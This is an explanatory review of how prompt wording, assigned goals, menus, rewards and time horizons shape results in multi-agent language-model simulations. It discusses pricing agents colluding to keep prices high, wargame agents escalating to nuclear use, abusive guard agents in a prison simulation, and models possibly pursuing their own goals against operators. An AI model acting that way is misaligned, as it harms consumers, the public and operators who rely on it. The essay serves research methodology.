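The results may also reflect a wording effect that the experiment was not designed to measure. If moral language added 19.3 percentage points, the neutral version can't have produced more than about 81% cooperation. Yet GPT-5.2 with the same prose persona reached 98.2% in the layout experiment. A difference in the published prompts may explain this. All three framings end with an instruction that the agent's goal is to maximise its total points, whereas the game's general template has an instruction to choose a reasonable action. The sentence about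 maximising points may have lowered cooperation by 17 percentage points or more, nearly as much as moral language raised it.

The way the prompt displayed past rounds mattered much less. The researchers showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6.2 points in GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points in Gemini, though the Gemini difference was not statistically significant. So not every format change has a large effect, and researchers have to test which ones do.

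### How interaction enlarges or hides a difference

A small change in one agent's behaviour can grow when other agents respond to it. Suppose two agents start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, but each sometimes defects by mistake when it should have cooperated, 1% of the time under one wording and 10% under another.

| Cooperation rate | 1% slips | 10% slips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
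| Against an opponent who always cooperates | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Against each other, average of ten rounds | 95% | 59% | 36 points |
| Against each other, in round ten | 90% | 35% | 56 points |

Against the patient opponent, each slip affects one round. Between two copiers, the other agent copies the slip, the first copies it back, and the defection never ends. An agent cooperates in round *t* only if neither agent has slipped at any of the *t* decisions leading up to its move. If the slip rate is *s*, the probability of this is (1 − *s*)^*t*. This turns a 9-point difference in the agents into a 36-point difference in the simulation.

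Interaction can also hide the effect of wording. If one wording makes an agent retaliate and another makes it forgive, the two versions behave very differently against an opponent who always defects. When two such agents play each other and neither defects first, the difference doesn't show in their behavior.

Ye and colleagues found both patterns. They compared the average size of the layout effect across the four simple programs with its size between two copies of the model. The gap between prose and bullets grew from 27 to 75 points in GPT-5.2, from 32 to 78 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 7 to 36 in Gemini, but shrank from 10 to 1 in DeepSeek. The gap between prose and the table shrank from 59 points to 1 in GPT-5.2.

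The GPT-5.2 results with the table suggest that something besides the exchange of moves contributed to all of this. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues reported that against the program that always cooperates, these agents earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the prose agents must have cooperated in practically every round, and the table agents must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Between two copies, however, table agents cooperated in 97% of rounds, so most of them must have opened with cooperation.

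In the first round, neither side has seen the other's move, but the prompts differ. An agent playing against a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed policy, while an agent playing against another model is told that its opponent is a model with the same prompt framing. If the two papers otherwise used the same prompts, this difference must have changed the opening move, because nothing else had happened yet. The measured amplification therefore combines the effect of the opponent's description with the effect of its actual play. Separating them would require a version in which the agents read the same description of their opponent in both cases.

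The same team also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullets into prose hardly changed the kind of action agents took, which matched in 99.7% of paired decisions, but it did change whom they answered. Agents picked the same author in 55% of paired decisions, although this figure counts decisions with no target as mismatches, and some mismatches would occur between any two runs.

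With prose, GPT-5.2 agents responded to agents from other opinion groups about five percentage points more often. By the last round, they also scored 0.194 lower on a measure of how strongly agents keep to their own group, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that agents answer only their own group. This is a large change, since the standard set-up scored about 0.25 in the earlier paper. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, prose instead reduced responses across groups by about seven percentage points. Checking only how often agents posted and replied would have missed the effect of the format on GPT-5.2.

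### The story around a task

Most simulations change far more than the format of a prompt. They put agents in a setting such as a hospital, an office or a village, which comes with its own expectations. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories. A student traces a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer finds a fault in a company's IT system, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a mansion.

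Each game has four stages and six locations. An agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests and move around. It can use each source once per stage, and keeps only its previous answer from one stage to the next. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters) played the games with ten personas based on learning styles, such as "methodical" or "big-picture", for a total of 1,890 sessions.

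All three models read most in the IT story, talked most in the medical one and tested most in the crime one. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the persona did. From an agent's behaviour, a simple classifier could identify the story at least 99.7% of the time, but the persona only 25% to 41% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

These habits were not always useful. Reading more was associated with success in the IT game, but in two of the three models, agents who talked more in the medical game did worse, as did agents who tested more in the mansion. Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to associations in the training text, where doctors consult, engineers look things up and detectives examine evidence.

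Renaming the actions did not remove the effect. When the researchers replaced action names such as "read" and "talk" with meaningless codes for GPT-4o, the share of talking in the medical game rose from 31% to 52%. Direct orders worked better. Agents told to spend at least 60% of their actions on one type usually did more of it, but how much more still depended on the story.

Within a single story, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but these effects did not transfer between stories. A classifier trained on the personas in one game did no better than chance in the next. Personas transferred best when their descriptions pointed clearly to an available action, as "prefers learning through conversation" points to talking. When Wang and colleagues rewrote that persona in abstract language about "collaborative epistemic exchange", its consistency across stories, measured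 as a correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. This agrees with the evidence that personas have the largest effects when they describe something directly relevant to the choice.

The 5-to-31 range comes from comparing three vivid settings with ten fairly mild learning styles, so it may not apply to stories and personas in general. A stronger persona, such as a ruthless trader, might have had more effect relative to the story. The models are also older, and each agent played alone. The story also carries information about where the answer is likely to be. A person who hears that a company's server is down, for example, has good reason to look for a manual. Even so, residents of a simulated town who investigate, trade or gossip may be doing what people in such stories usually do.

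### Groups that rarely disagree

Simulations can be oversensitive to wording and also insensitive to things that ought to matter. In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a simulated team (three, five, seven or nine members), its mix of expertise and its type of task (generating ideas, choosing between options, negotiating or carrying out a plan). They ran every combination in three software frameworks, which gave 96 settings. GPT-4.1 played the team members, and another model labelled each statement as, for example, a suggestion, an agreement or a disagreement.

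The type of task made the clearest difference. Teams carrying out a plan talked more about timing and technical coordination, as one would expect. The effect of team size depended on the software. In the "Scripted" framework, where one process generates the whole conversation, signs of consensus rose steadily as the team grew, although larger teams usually have more to disagree about. In Sotopia and TinyTroupe, where the agents are more independent, signs of consensus showed no steady trend as teams grew.

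Disagreement was rare in every framework, and negotiation tasks did little to raise it. The simulated wargame teams described earlier disagreed just as rarely. The labelling model may have missed some polite dissent, and the human check of its labels covered only 50 statements, which might be too few to reveal this. But a general tendency to agree is the more likely explanation, because the pattern appeared in all three frameworks. A simulation with this tendency cannot show that a policy avoids conflict, because there would be little conflict without the policy either.

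The mix of expertise had no significant effect. However, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, because they used a very strict significance threshold and two of the frameworks had only three scenarios per setting.

### Prices that depend on a phrase

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, and seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions substantially changed how far above it they were.

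*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the main experiment, in which two firms each delegated pricing to GPT-4. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 after testing whether candidate models could find a profitable price as a monopolist. For each of two prompts, they ran 21 simulations of 300 periods. They then compared prices in the last 50 periods with the Nash equilibrium price and with the higher price that a monopolist owning both firms would charge.

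One prompt stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability. The other mentioned exploration and aggressive pricing, and said that a firm can sell more by undercutting its competitor. An ordinary manager could have written either. Fish and colleagues identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices. The copying example is relevant here because a price war is a chain of responses, so a phrase that makes each agent slightly more reluctant to undercut may keep both firms' prices up for a long time.

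*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gave the same prompts, which it calls "collusive" and "competitive", to a newer model, GPT-4o, for three runs of 300 rounds each. It describes the profit-protecting version as generally steering agents towards higher prices, although three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) told the agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. Prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of the product and below the Nash price expected under normal competition. This suggests that the agents were following the instruction more than working out which prices would be most profitable.

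These prompts differ in content as well as wording. Telling an agent that undercutting sells more draws its attention to an option, and telling it not to collude adds an instruction. Still, a single prompt can't show whether a model colludes. Checking a firm's instructions for the word "collude" wouldn't help much either, since the prompt that kept prices high was about protecting profits.

### Altering a situation and re-describing it

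The results of every empirical method depend on how the study is set up. Older computer simulations are sensitive to their starting conditions, and experiments on people are sensitive to who takes part and how the questions are put. Ye and colleagues accept this but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with it. Social scientists, for instance, rerun an analysis under many reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Simulations with language models need such routines too, and their results also depend on the text of the prompt, where nobody can tell in advance which detail will matter.

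The reply is right, but it leaves open which kinds of sensitivity count against a result. A change to the simulated situation can legitimately change the outcome. In the social-network simulation, Ye and colleagues started some runs with like-minded agents already more often connected, and the share of interactions within opinion groups rose from 46% to 54%. This is a finding about the conditions under which echo chambers form in the simulation, not a defect, and a careful author would state those conditions along with the result.

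Some changes to a prompt only re-describe the situation, such as presenting a character in bullets instead of a paragraph. No theory of cooperation predicts that this would affect whether people cooperate, so a result that depends on it can't be evidence for such a theory.

Many changes fall in between. To judge them, we can ask whether a careful reader who understood both versions would have any reason to act differently. The reader would have hardly any reason to act differently if the bullet list became a table, but may have one if "defect" became "exploit the other person", since the second wording suggests how the act will be seen. Changing an IT fault to a theft clearly gives the reader a reason. Ye and colleagues take a similar view of moral framing. Because it has a counterpart in human life, they would limit a claim about cooperation to the framing tested, but they count dependence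 on persona layout as a fault of the implementation.

One round of these checks can't settle which details of a simulation are harmless. In the team's earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five increased clustering by opinion, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, with the same model and the same 30 runs per condition, the number of posts had almost no effect, while the activity rate had a clear one. The two papers used different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of the longer feed also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001.

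For researchers who study the models themselves, this sensitivity is also a finding. With this persona and in this game, GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation varies with how the prompt is written. An average over prose, bullets and table would be meaningful only if the three layouts were about equally common where the model will be used. A company that writes its agents' instructions as bullet lists should test them in that format.

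## Assigned goals and instructions that dictate the outcome

Changing a persona's layout can shift a result unintentionally, but researchers write goals into prompts deliberately, because agents need something to do. This becomes a problem when a researcher reports the behaviour a goal calls for as something the agents arrived at by themselves.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents in a simulated market will cheat their customers. The researcher can settle the answer in advance in four ways, often without noticing:

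| What fixes the result | How it might look in the market | A further run that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objective | "Finish the month richer than every rival" | Ask for a steady income instead |
| An instruction to show the behaviour | "Real traders bend the truth, and so should you" | Delete the sentence |
| A reward that only one kind of action earns | Honest goods sell at a loss, and agents without money starve | Let honest sales cover the cost of living |
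| A menu of actions that suggests what the game is about | "Hide a defect, forge a certificate, sabotage a rival, offer a price" | Add ordinary options, or let agents write their own moves |

The agents may well cheat in all four versions, and if they do, the researcher can truthfully report it. But a reader who sees only the outcome can't tell whether the same models would have traded honestly under other instructions.

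### Red, Blue and one added objective

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small set of crisis games that shows how much an objective may matter. AI systems played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation because of earlier studies.

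In the first version, the players set their own agendas. They avoided war over several turns but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

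The objective makes the peaceful endings of the earlier games count as failures for Red, even though it doesn't mention force. A truce leaves the dispute unresolved, and a compromise resolves it partly on Blue's terms, so Red could now succeed peacefully only if Blue gave in.

The evidence is thin, as League and Dawson stress. They played "just a few runs" of each version, and at one point call the whole exercise a three-run study. They don't name the model or say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, they never tested the objective without the weapons Red could use to pursue it.

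League and Dawson contrast their games with those of Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, where three frontier models chose from a 30-option escalation ladder and, by their account, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The two set-ups differ in at least two respects, which makes four combinations:

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | Red and Blue, first two versions: no war | Neither study tried this |
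| The game sets the goal | Red and Blue, third version: nuclear use | Payne: nuclear use in most games |

The left column suggests that an assigned goal can be enough to produce nuclear use even when players write their own moves. The cell for a menu without an assigned goal is empty, so it is unknown whether a menu could produce nuclear use without one. League and Dawson propose to fill in all four cells using one fixed model version and one scenario, which they think would take a few hundred runs. If nuclear use were common in every cell, neither the goal nor the menu could be the main cause.

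They hypothesize that escalation depends on the game's objectives and not on the model's disposition. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who trace escalation to training text full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory. Both explanations could be partly right. The objective explains why Red would not accept a truce, but Red could have pursued that objective through a blockade, a bribe or years of hard bargaining. How readily a model moves from an ordinary aim to a nuclear weapon is itself a disposition. Measuring it requires giving several models the same objective and comparing what they do.

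### Eight nations with goals and a menu

An older study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), made that comparison. It simulated eight nations over 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The same model played all eight nations in any one run. The researchers named the nations after colours and gave each a short history and a set of goals, loosely based on real countries. Some nations were "revisionist", meaning that their goal was to change the world order, and others had the goal of keeping it.

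Each turn, an agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages. The prompt told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. After each turn, a separate model summarised what had happened.

All five models showed some escalation. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so the results do not describe current systems. The design still matters because later studies borrowed from it.

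Escalation occurred even in the scenario that Rivera and colleagues called neutral. "Neutral" meant only that no nation had invaded or hacked another before the first turn. The nations still had their written goals, some of which conflicted, so the escalation may not be evidence of a warlike disposition.

Every model received the same goals, so the goals can't explain why the models differed. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, reports that GPT-4-Base made the most escalatory and least predictable decisions. It was the only model that hadn't been trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues had to give it a shorter record of past actions, but their checks suggested that this made little difference. It seems likely, then, that the goals helped create the conflicts and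 that the model affected how far they escalated.

The brief's online summary says that each agent received "background information on its nation" but not that this information included conflicting goals. The original paper does warn that its results depend on the details of its prompts. A policymaker who read only the summary would have had no reason to ask about the prompts.

### A lopsided menu

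The way the researchers scored the 27 actions is another problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that scores ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. Even if 26 actions scored −2 and only one scored 60, the average would be above zero, at (26 × −2 + 60) / 27, or about 0.3. The real average must be higher, because the menu also included actions such as cyberattacks.

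A nuclear-armed agent that picked its actions at random would score as escalatory, so a positive score doesn't show a disposition to escalate without a comparison to this random baseline. Rivera and colleagues had other evidence, including arms races and written reasoning that sometimes justified first strikes.

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario ten times per condition with Mistral-7B, a small open model. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. This fits the point about random choice, because a less random agent makes fewer stray choices, and a single stray choice on this menu can add 60 points. Fewer stray choices would lower the score even if the same actions remained the most likely, though this may not be the whole explanation.

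They also changed what the agents had to write about before acting. The additions came to fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800:

| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Think about balancing objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | −57% |

When the prompt included a request for de-escalation strategies, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per run to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, because a user with no technical training can control escalation.

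This is reasonable advice for users, though it rests on one small model. It is weak evidence about the model's disposition, because the agents de-escalated after the prompt asked them to. A request to think about seizing the initiative might have moved the score just as far in the other direction. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the study didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their assigned objectives, so some of the de-escalation may have come from agents neglecting their goals.

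Any list of options influences what a model chooses, but if models write their own moves, somebody has to decide what each move achieves. Some precautions are easy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffles the order of its answers and repeats its runs, which deals with any preference for the first or last option. Shuffling can't correct for the selection of options, such as a list that is mostly military.

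### Instructions that ask for the effect

*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that studies commonly instruct agents to show the behaviour under study, though this should be the easiest of the four faults to avoid. The audit covered 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It checked them against six requirements: varied personas, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the experimenter, agents that don't know what the study is testing, and comparison with human data.

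Minimal control is the most important requirement here. An instruction violates it if the simulation would still run without the instruction but the reported effect would probably disappear. A study of rumours has to tell agents to talk to their neighbours, but it doesn't have to tell them to be sceptical. A study of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears, can fairly give an agent a number but not tell it to pay attention to that number.

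Six language models applied this rule to the studies' prompts, and in 50.6% of their verdicts they judged that a prompt steered the agents too much. This figure is uncertain, partly because the models differed widely. GPT-5.6 passed only 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judgement averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also tended to object to personality traits that human experts considered a legitimate way to vary the agents, so the true share of over-controlled studies may be below half.

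Some of the failures are probably harmless. Only 13% of studies of hidden-role games passed, but a player has to know to hide its role. Only 6% of studies of persuasion and debate passed, and those failures may be more serious if a study concludes that agents are stubborn or persuasive by nature.

In the audit, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one requirement. This figure is less informative about research on the models themselves. Such research can be done without human data, but researchers still have to establish whether the behaviour came from the instructions.

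Recognition of the experiment's purpose rose from 50.8% in a pilot with older models to 65.2% in the full audit. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise may reflect the different sample.

### Five experiments run again

The auditors also repeated five published experiments after removing the faults they had found. The clearest case is a fake-news simulation that starts with two agents believing a false story. In each round, agents talk to randomly chosen others, reflect on what they have heard and decide whether to believe the story. The original study was meant to test whether such a society reproduces confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. The agents were told in their prompt that people often have this bias and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency".

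With that instruction, 56.1% of agents believed the story, compared with 32.8% without it. A gap of about 16 percentage points remained when the auditors rephrased the prompts. In their written reasoning, agents given the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification.

The auditors write that the effect "largely collapsed", which is a little strong, because a third of the agents still believed the story without the instruction. The instruction therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the original belief. The remaining belief might reflect gullibility, politeness or the plausibility of particular stories. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as a hurricane at the equator, every agent disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly all runs without the instruction.

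The balance-theory experiment mentioned earlier had no instruction of this kind, but its prompt asked whether an agent's new opinion of another would be positive or negative, which in effect limited the answer to two options taken from the theory. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation rather than read them in the prompt, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically commented on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both.

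That redesign changed several things at once, so the auditors also tested each change separately. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference. Varied personas lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 points, and hiding the cues to the theory lowered it by 26. Hiding the cues therefore accounts for most of the drop in the original effect.

Instructions can also hide an effect. In a simulated game of telephone, 15 agents were told to pass a message along a chain "as accurately as possible". The message drifted faster without this phrase. The auditors add that the drift without it did not differ significantly from the drift in a group told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the estimate for that comparison was very imprecise, so this is weak evidence that the two were alike.

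In a fourth experiment, on herd behaviour, each agent was originally told how many others had chosen each answer. The herd effect shrank when agents had to learn the others' views through discussion.

The fifth result held up in the audit. In the original study, agents joined a network one at a time, each newcomer was told how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became very well connected. The auditors withheld these numbers and let the agents get to know one another through conversation. A few agents again made far more friends than the rest, and the two distributions were statistically indistinguishable. A finding may therefore be right even if the original prompt gave away the answer and so did not test it.

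The five experiments can't show how many of the other studies would fail in the same way. The auditors chose these five because each had a known fault, made a claim about human behaviour and came with complete code.

### Rewards outside the prompt

Objectives and instructions appear in the prompt, but reward rules are easier to overlook because they may appear only in the program. Reward rules can also change a population without changing any agent. If only sales pay for food and agents without food disappear, a town of bakers, poets and traders will end up with only traders. A researcher who counts occupations on the last day might conclude that the agents had become commercial, when in fact the other agents had disappeared.

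Emergence World, the study of five parallel towns, had a rule of this kind. Residents needed credits to renew their energy and died when it ran out, and they could earn credits only by finishing in the top three of a vote held every two days, according to the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (*AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘*, 2026).

Researchers can separate a preference from a response to the reward by giving a second activity the same reward. If agents still choose to trade when poetry would feed them equally well, something other than the reward must explain their choice.

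### A guard, a prisoner and two kinds of instruction

Most prompts contain both a goal and a persona, so researchers must vary them independently to see what each contributes. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025) does this in a setting taken from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended the study early. The aim was to study how agents behave in a hierarchy, not to reproduce the human results.

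One agent played a guard, whose goal was always to maintain order and control. Another played a prisoner, whose goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard's personality was abusive, respectful or "blank" (not stated), and the prisoner's was rebellious, peaceful or blank. Six models produced 2,400 conversations of 19 messages each, with the guard speaking first and last. The researchers dropped two models whose conversations kept failing, most often because the agents swapped roles and the guard asked to be let out. That left 1,600 conversations for analysis.

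The prisoner's goal strongly affected whether the prisoner achieved it. *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an account from FBK, the research institute where several of the study's authors work, reports that a request for yard time was 35 times likelier to succeed than an escape attempt. This is probably an odds ratio, which is what Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the study with five models. An odds ratio exaggerates how much likelier one outcome is than another when the likelier one is common. In the earlier version, Llama 3 prisoners won yard time in 65.3% of conversations and escaped in 3.4%, a 19-fold difference in frequency but about a 54-fold difference in odds.

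The guard's personality affected how abusive the conversations were, but the goal made almost no difference. An automatic classifier labelled each message as toxic or not. Compared with a guard that had no assigned personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12.

The design is too limited to show that goals drive persuasion and personas drive abuse. Telling a guard to be abusive and then counting abusive messages is close to instructing the agent to show the behaviour under study, so the 25-point difference mainly confirms that the models followed the persona. The finding about goals comes from comparing two goals for the prisoner. The guard's goal stayed the same throughout, although the guard produced most of the toxicity.

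The study's most quoted result is that toxic behaviour also appeared when the guard's and prisoner's personalities were both left blank. FBK concludes that assigning a hierarchical role was enough to cause it. But the guard was still placed in a prison and told to maintain control. In some conversations the prompt also named the Stanford experiment or warned of toxic language, though in the earlier version these additions had only a minor effect. To find out whether rank alone produces abuse, the researchers would need to test a guard with the same authority but a different goal, such as preparing the prisoner for release.

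The agents in the blank condition were abusive without an abusive persona, so a persona can't explain their abuse. The abuse also didn't seem to build up during the exchange. In the earlier version, it mostly stayed level or peaked in the first few messages, and statistical tests found little sign that one agent's hostility predicted the other's next message. This suggests that the opening prompt largely determined the tone.

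### Deployed agents have goals too

Rivera and colleagues anticipated the objection that their prompts gave models goals and historical context. They expected military and diplomatic users to do the same, so a simulation with goals might resemble real use more closely than one without. This also applies in commerce. A company deploys an agent to sell, schedule or negotiate, and a test that gives the agent nothing to achieve would leave out the pressure that might lead it to misbehave.

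This reply succeeds against the demand that agents should have no goals. It leaves two situations in which a goal is still a fault.

The goal in a simulation may not be representative of those that operators assign. Many governments would like to settle a border dispute on their own terms, as Red is told to do, but they also want to keep their allies, their trade and their cities. If Red's prompt left out these other aims, it was unrealistic. The same would be true of a prompt that told a sales agent to maximise revenue and didn't mention refunds, complaints or the law, unless companies really do write such prompts. Some may, and the test would be fair for them.

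Assigning a goal is also a fault when the researcher claims that the behaviour was spontaneous. The fake-news study made this mistake when it presented a bias requested in its prompt as a property of the agent society. The same prompt would have been acceptable in a study of how false stories spread among people who already have the bias. Rivera and colleagues did better because they reported the goals and limited their claim to models under similar conditions. Their experiment does not support the unqualified claim that language models escalate.

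Between these extremes, we learn more from a behaviour the less the goal required it. A lie by an agent told to lie shows that it follows orders, but we learn more from a lie by an agent told to sell, because it could have sold honestly. Likewise, a nuclear strike by an agent told to settle a dispute is informative to the extent that the agent had other ways to try. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, judges why a model acted partly by looking at how the behaviour changes in similar runs. Such runs can help show whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict with its operator and still pursued a goal of its own.

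An assigned goal can reveal more about a model when its agents don't pursue the goal than when they do. In the earlier version of the prison study, 91% of the Llama 3 prisoners whose goal was to escape never tried to persuade the guard to let them. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the agents recognised how unlikely they were to succeed, but a reluctance to break the rules would have had the same result. A version with a sympathetic guard and an unlocked gate would help to tell these explanations apart.

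## Deadlines, known endings and short runs

Telling a model to be ahead by turn 15 gives it both a goal and a time limit, and the time limit alone can change its behaviour. A trader who expects to see the same customers for years has more reason to be honest than one who is closing the shop tonight. Simulations are often kept short to save money, and a result from the first hour may not hold in the second week.

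### Four meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for four different things:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 300 pricing periods in the GPT-4 pricing experiment |
| End rule | Players in the persona-layout experiment knew there would be ten rounds |
| Simulated calendar time | Ten years in Agentopia |
| Real running time | 15 days in Emergence World |

Simulated time is the least informative of these, because the experimenter decides how much happens in a day. At the eight-nation wargame's pace of one turn a day, each nation would take 365 turns in a simulated year, while an agent that acts once a week would take 52.

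That is little compared with the AI Village, a project in which agents work together on real computers. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page counts 358,414 computer actions by that agent in 2,038 active hours, or 176 an hour. At this rate, 365 actions take about two hours and 52 take 18 minutes. The comparison is rough, since a turn that sets a nation's policy involves more thought than a click. But many of the problems of long runs depend on how often a model reads and rewrites its own record, which the date in the prompt doesn't affect. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench also count time in simulated days, so the number of decisions per agent is the figure to look for.

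### When the future makes cooperation pay

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the end rule matters. With the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *d*, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect

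3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5, which means the game must be at least as likely to continue as to stop.

The threshold depends on the opponent. A player whose opponent copies its last move can alternate between defecting and cooperating and expect a total of 5/(1 − *d*²), which raises the threshold to two-thirds. A player whose opponent always defects does best by defecting too, however long the game lasts. A high *d* therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

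A known last round removes even that possibility, at least in theory. In round ten of ten, the other player has no later round in which to retaliate, so a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine won't be rewarded in round ten, and defecting is best in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first.

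A game of exactly ten rounds and a game with a 10% chance of stopping after each round both last ten rounds on average. Theory predicts defection in every round of the first game, but two players can keep cooperating in the second, where the chance of continuing, *d*, is 0.9. A paper that gives only the average length omits how the game ends, which the prediction depends on.

Models don't necessarily defect in the last round, even though a known ending gives them a reason to. In the ten-round persona-layout experiment, GPT-5.2 agents with a prose persona cooperated in 98.2% of rounds. Even if all their defections came in the last round, they cooperated in 82% of their final moves, when defecting could no longer hurt them. Researchers therefore have to measure how a particular model responds to a known ending.

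### Three chances of stopping

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance of stopping in tournaments of this game. Each of the tournaments compared here began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Every agent played every other, and after each of five phases, copies of the better-scoring strategies replaced some copies of the others. The models' prompt contained the payoffs, the chance of stopping, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise their total score.

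The table sets the expected scores from the formulas above beside what the two models did:

| Chance of stopping | *d* | Score for always cooperating | Score for always defecting | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI model's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory suggests. Its cooperation fell slightly while *d* stayed above the threshold and collapsed once *d* was below it. It finished the 75% tournament with 16 of the 24 places, while the OpenAI model had none left by the third phase.

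The OpenAI model seems to have largely ignored the chance that a match would end, rather than becoming more forgiving as that chance rose. When an opponent exploited the model and the match continued, it cooperated in the next round 15.5% of the time in the tournament with a 10% chance of stopping after each round, 18.5% at 25% and 16.7% at 75%. At 75%, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves and the model seldom had anything to retaliate against. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore overstate the change when they conclude that the model became a nearly pure cooperator as matches got shorter.

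The end rule and the number of rounds changed together across the tournaments, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies died out. Comparing opening moves in the first phase would avoid all of these problems, because no earlier play could have influenced those moves.

The models' written explanations suggest that Gemini used the end rule. In the 75% tournament, it referred to the horizon in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, compared with 3 of 10 for the OpenAI model. In one explanation, the OpenAI model noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then proposed cooperating to build trust. The results show that the same sentence about stopping can greatly change one model's behaviour while barely affecting another's. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how either company's current models play.

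### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Payne's nuclear crisis games, in which models chose from a 30-option ladder, used newer models and a much richer scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns, and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself.

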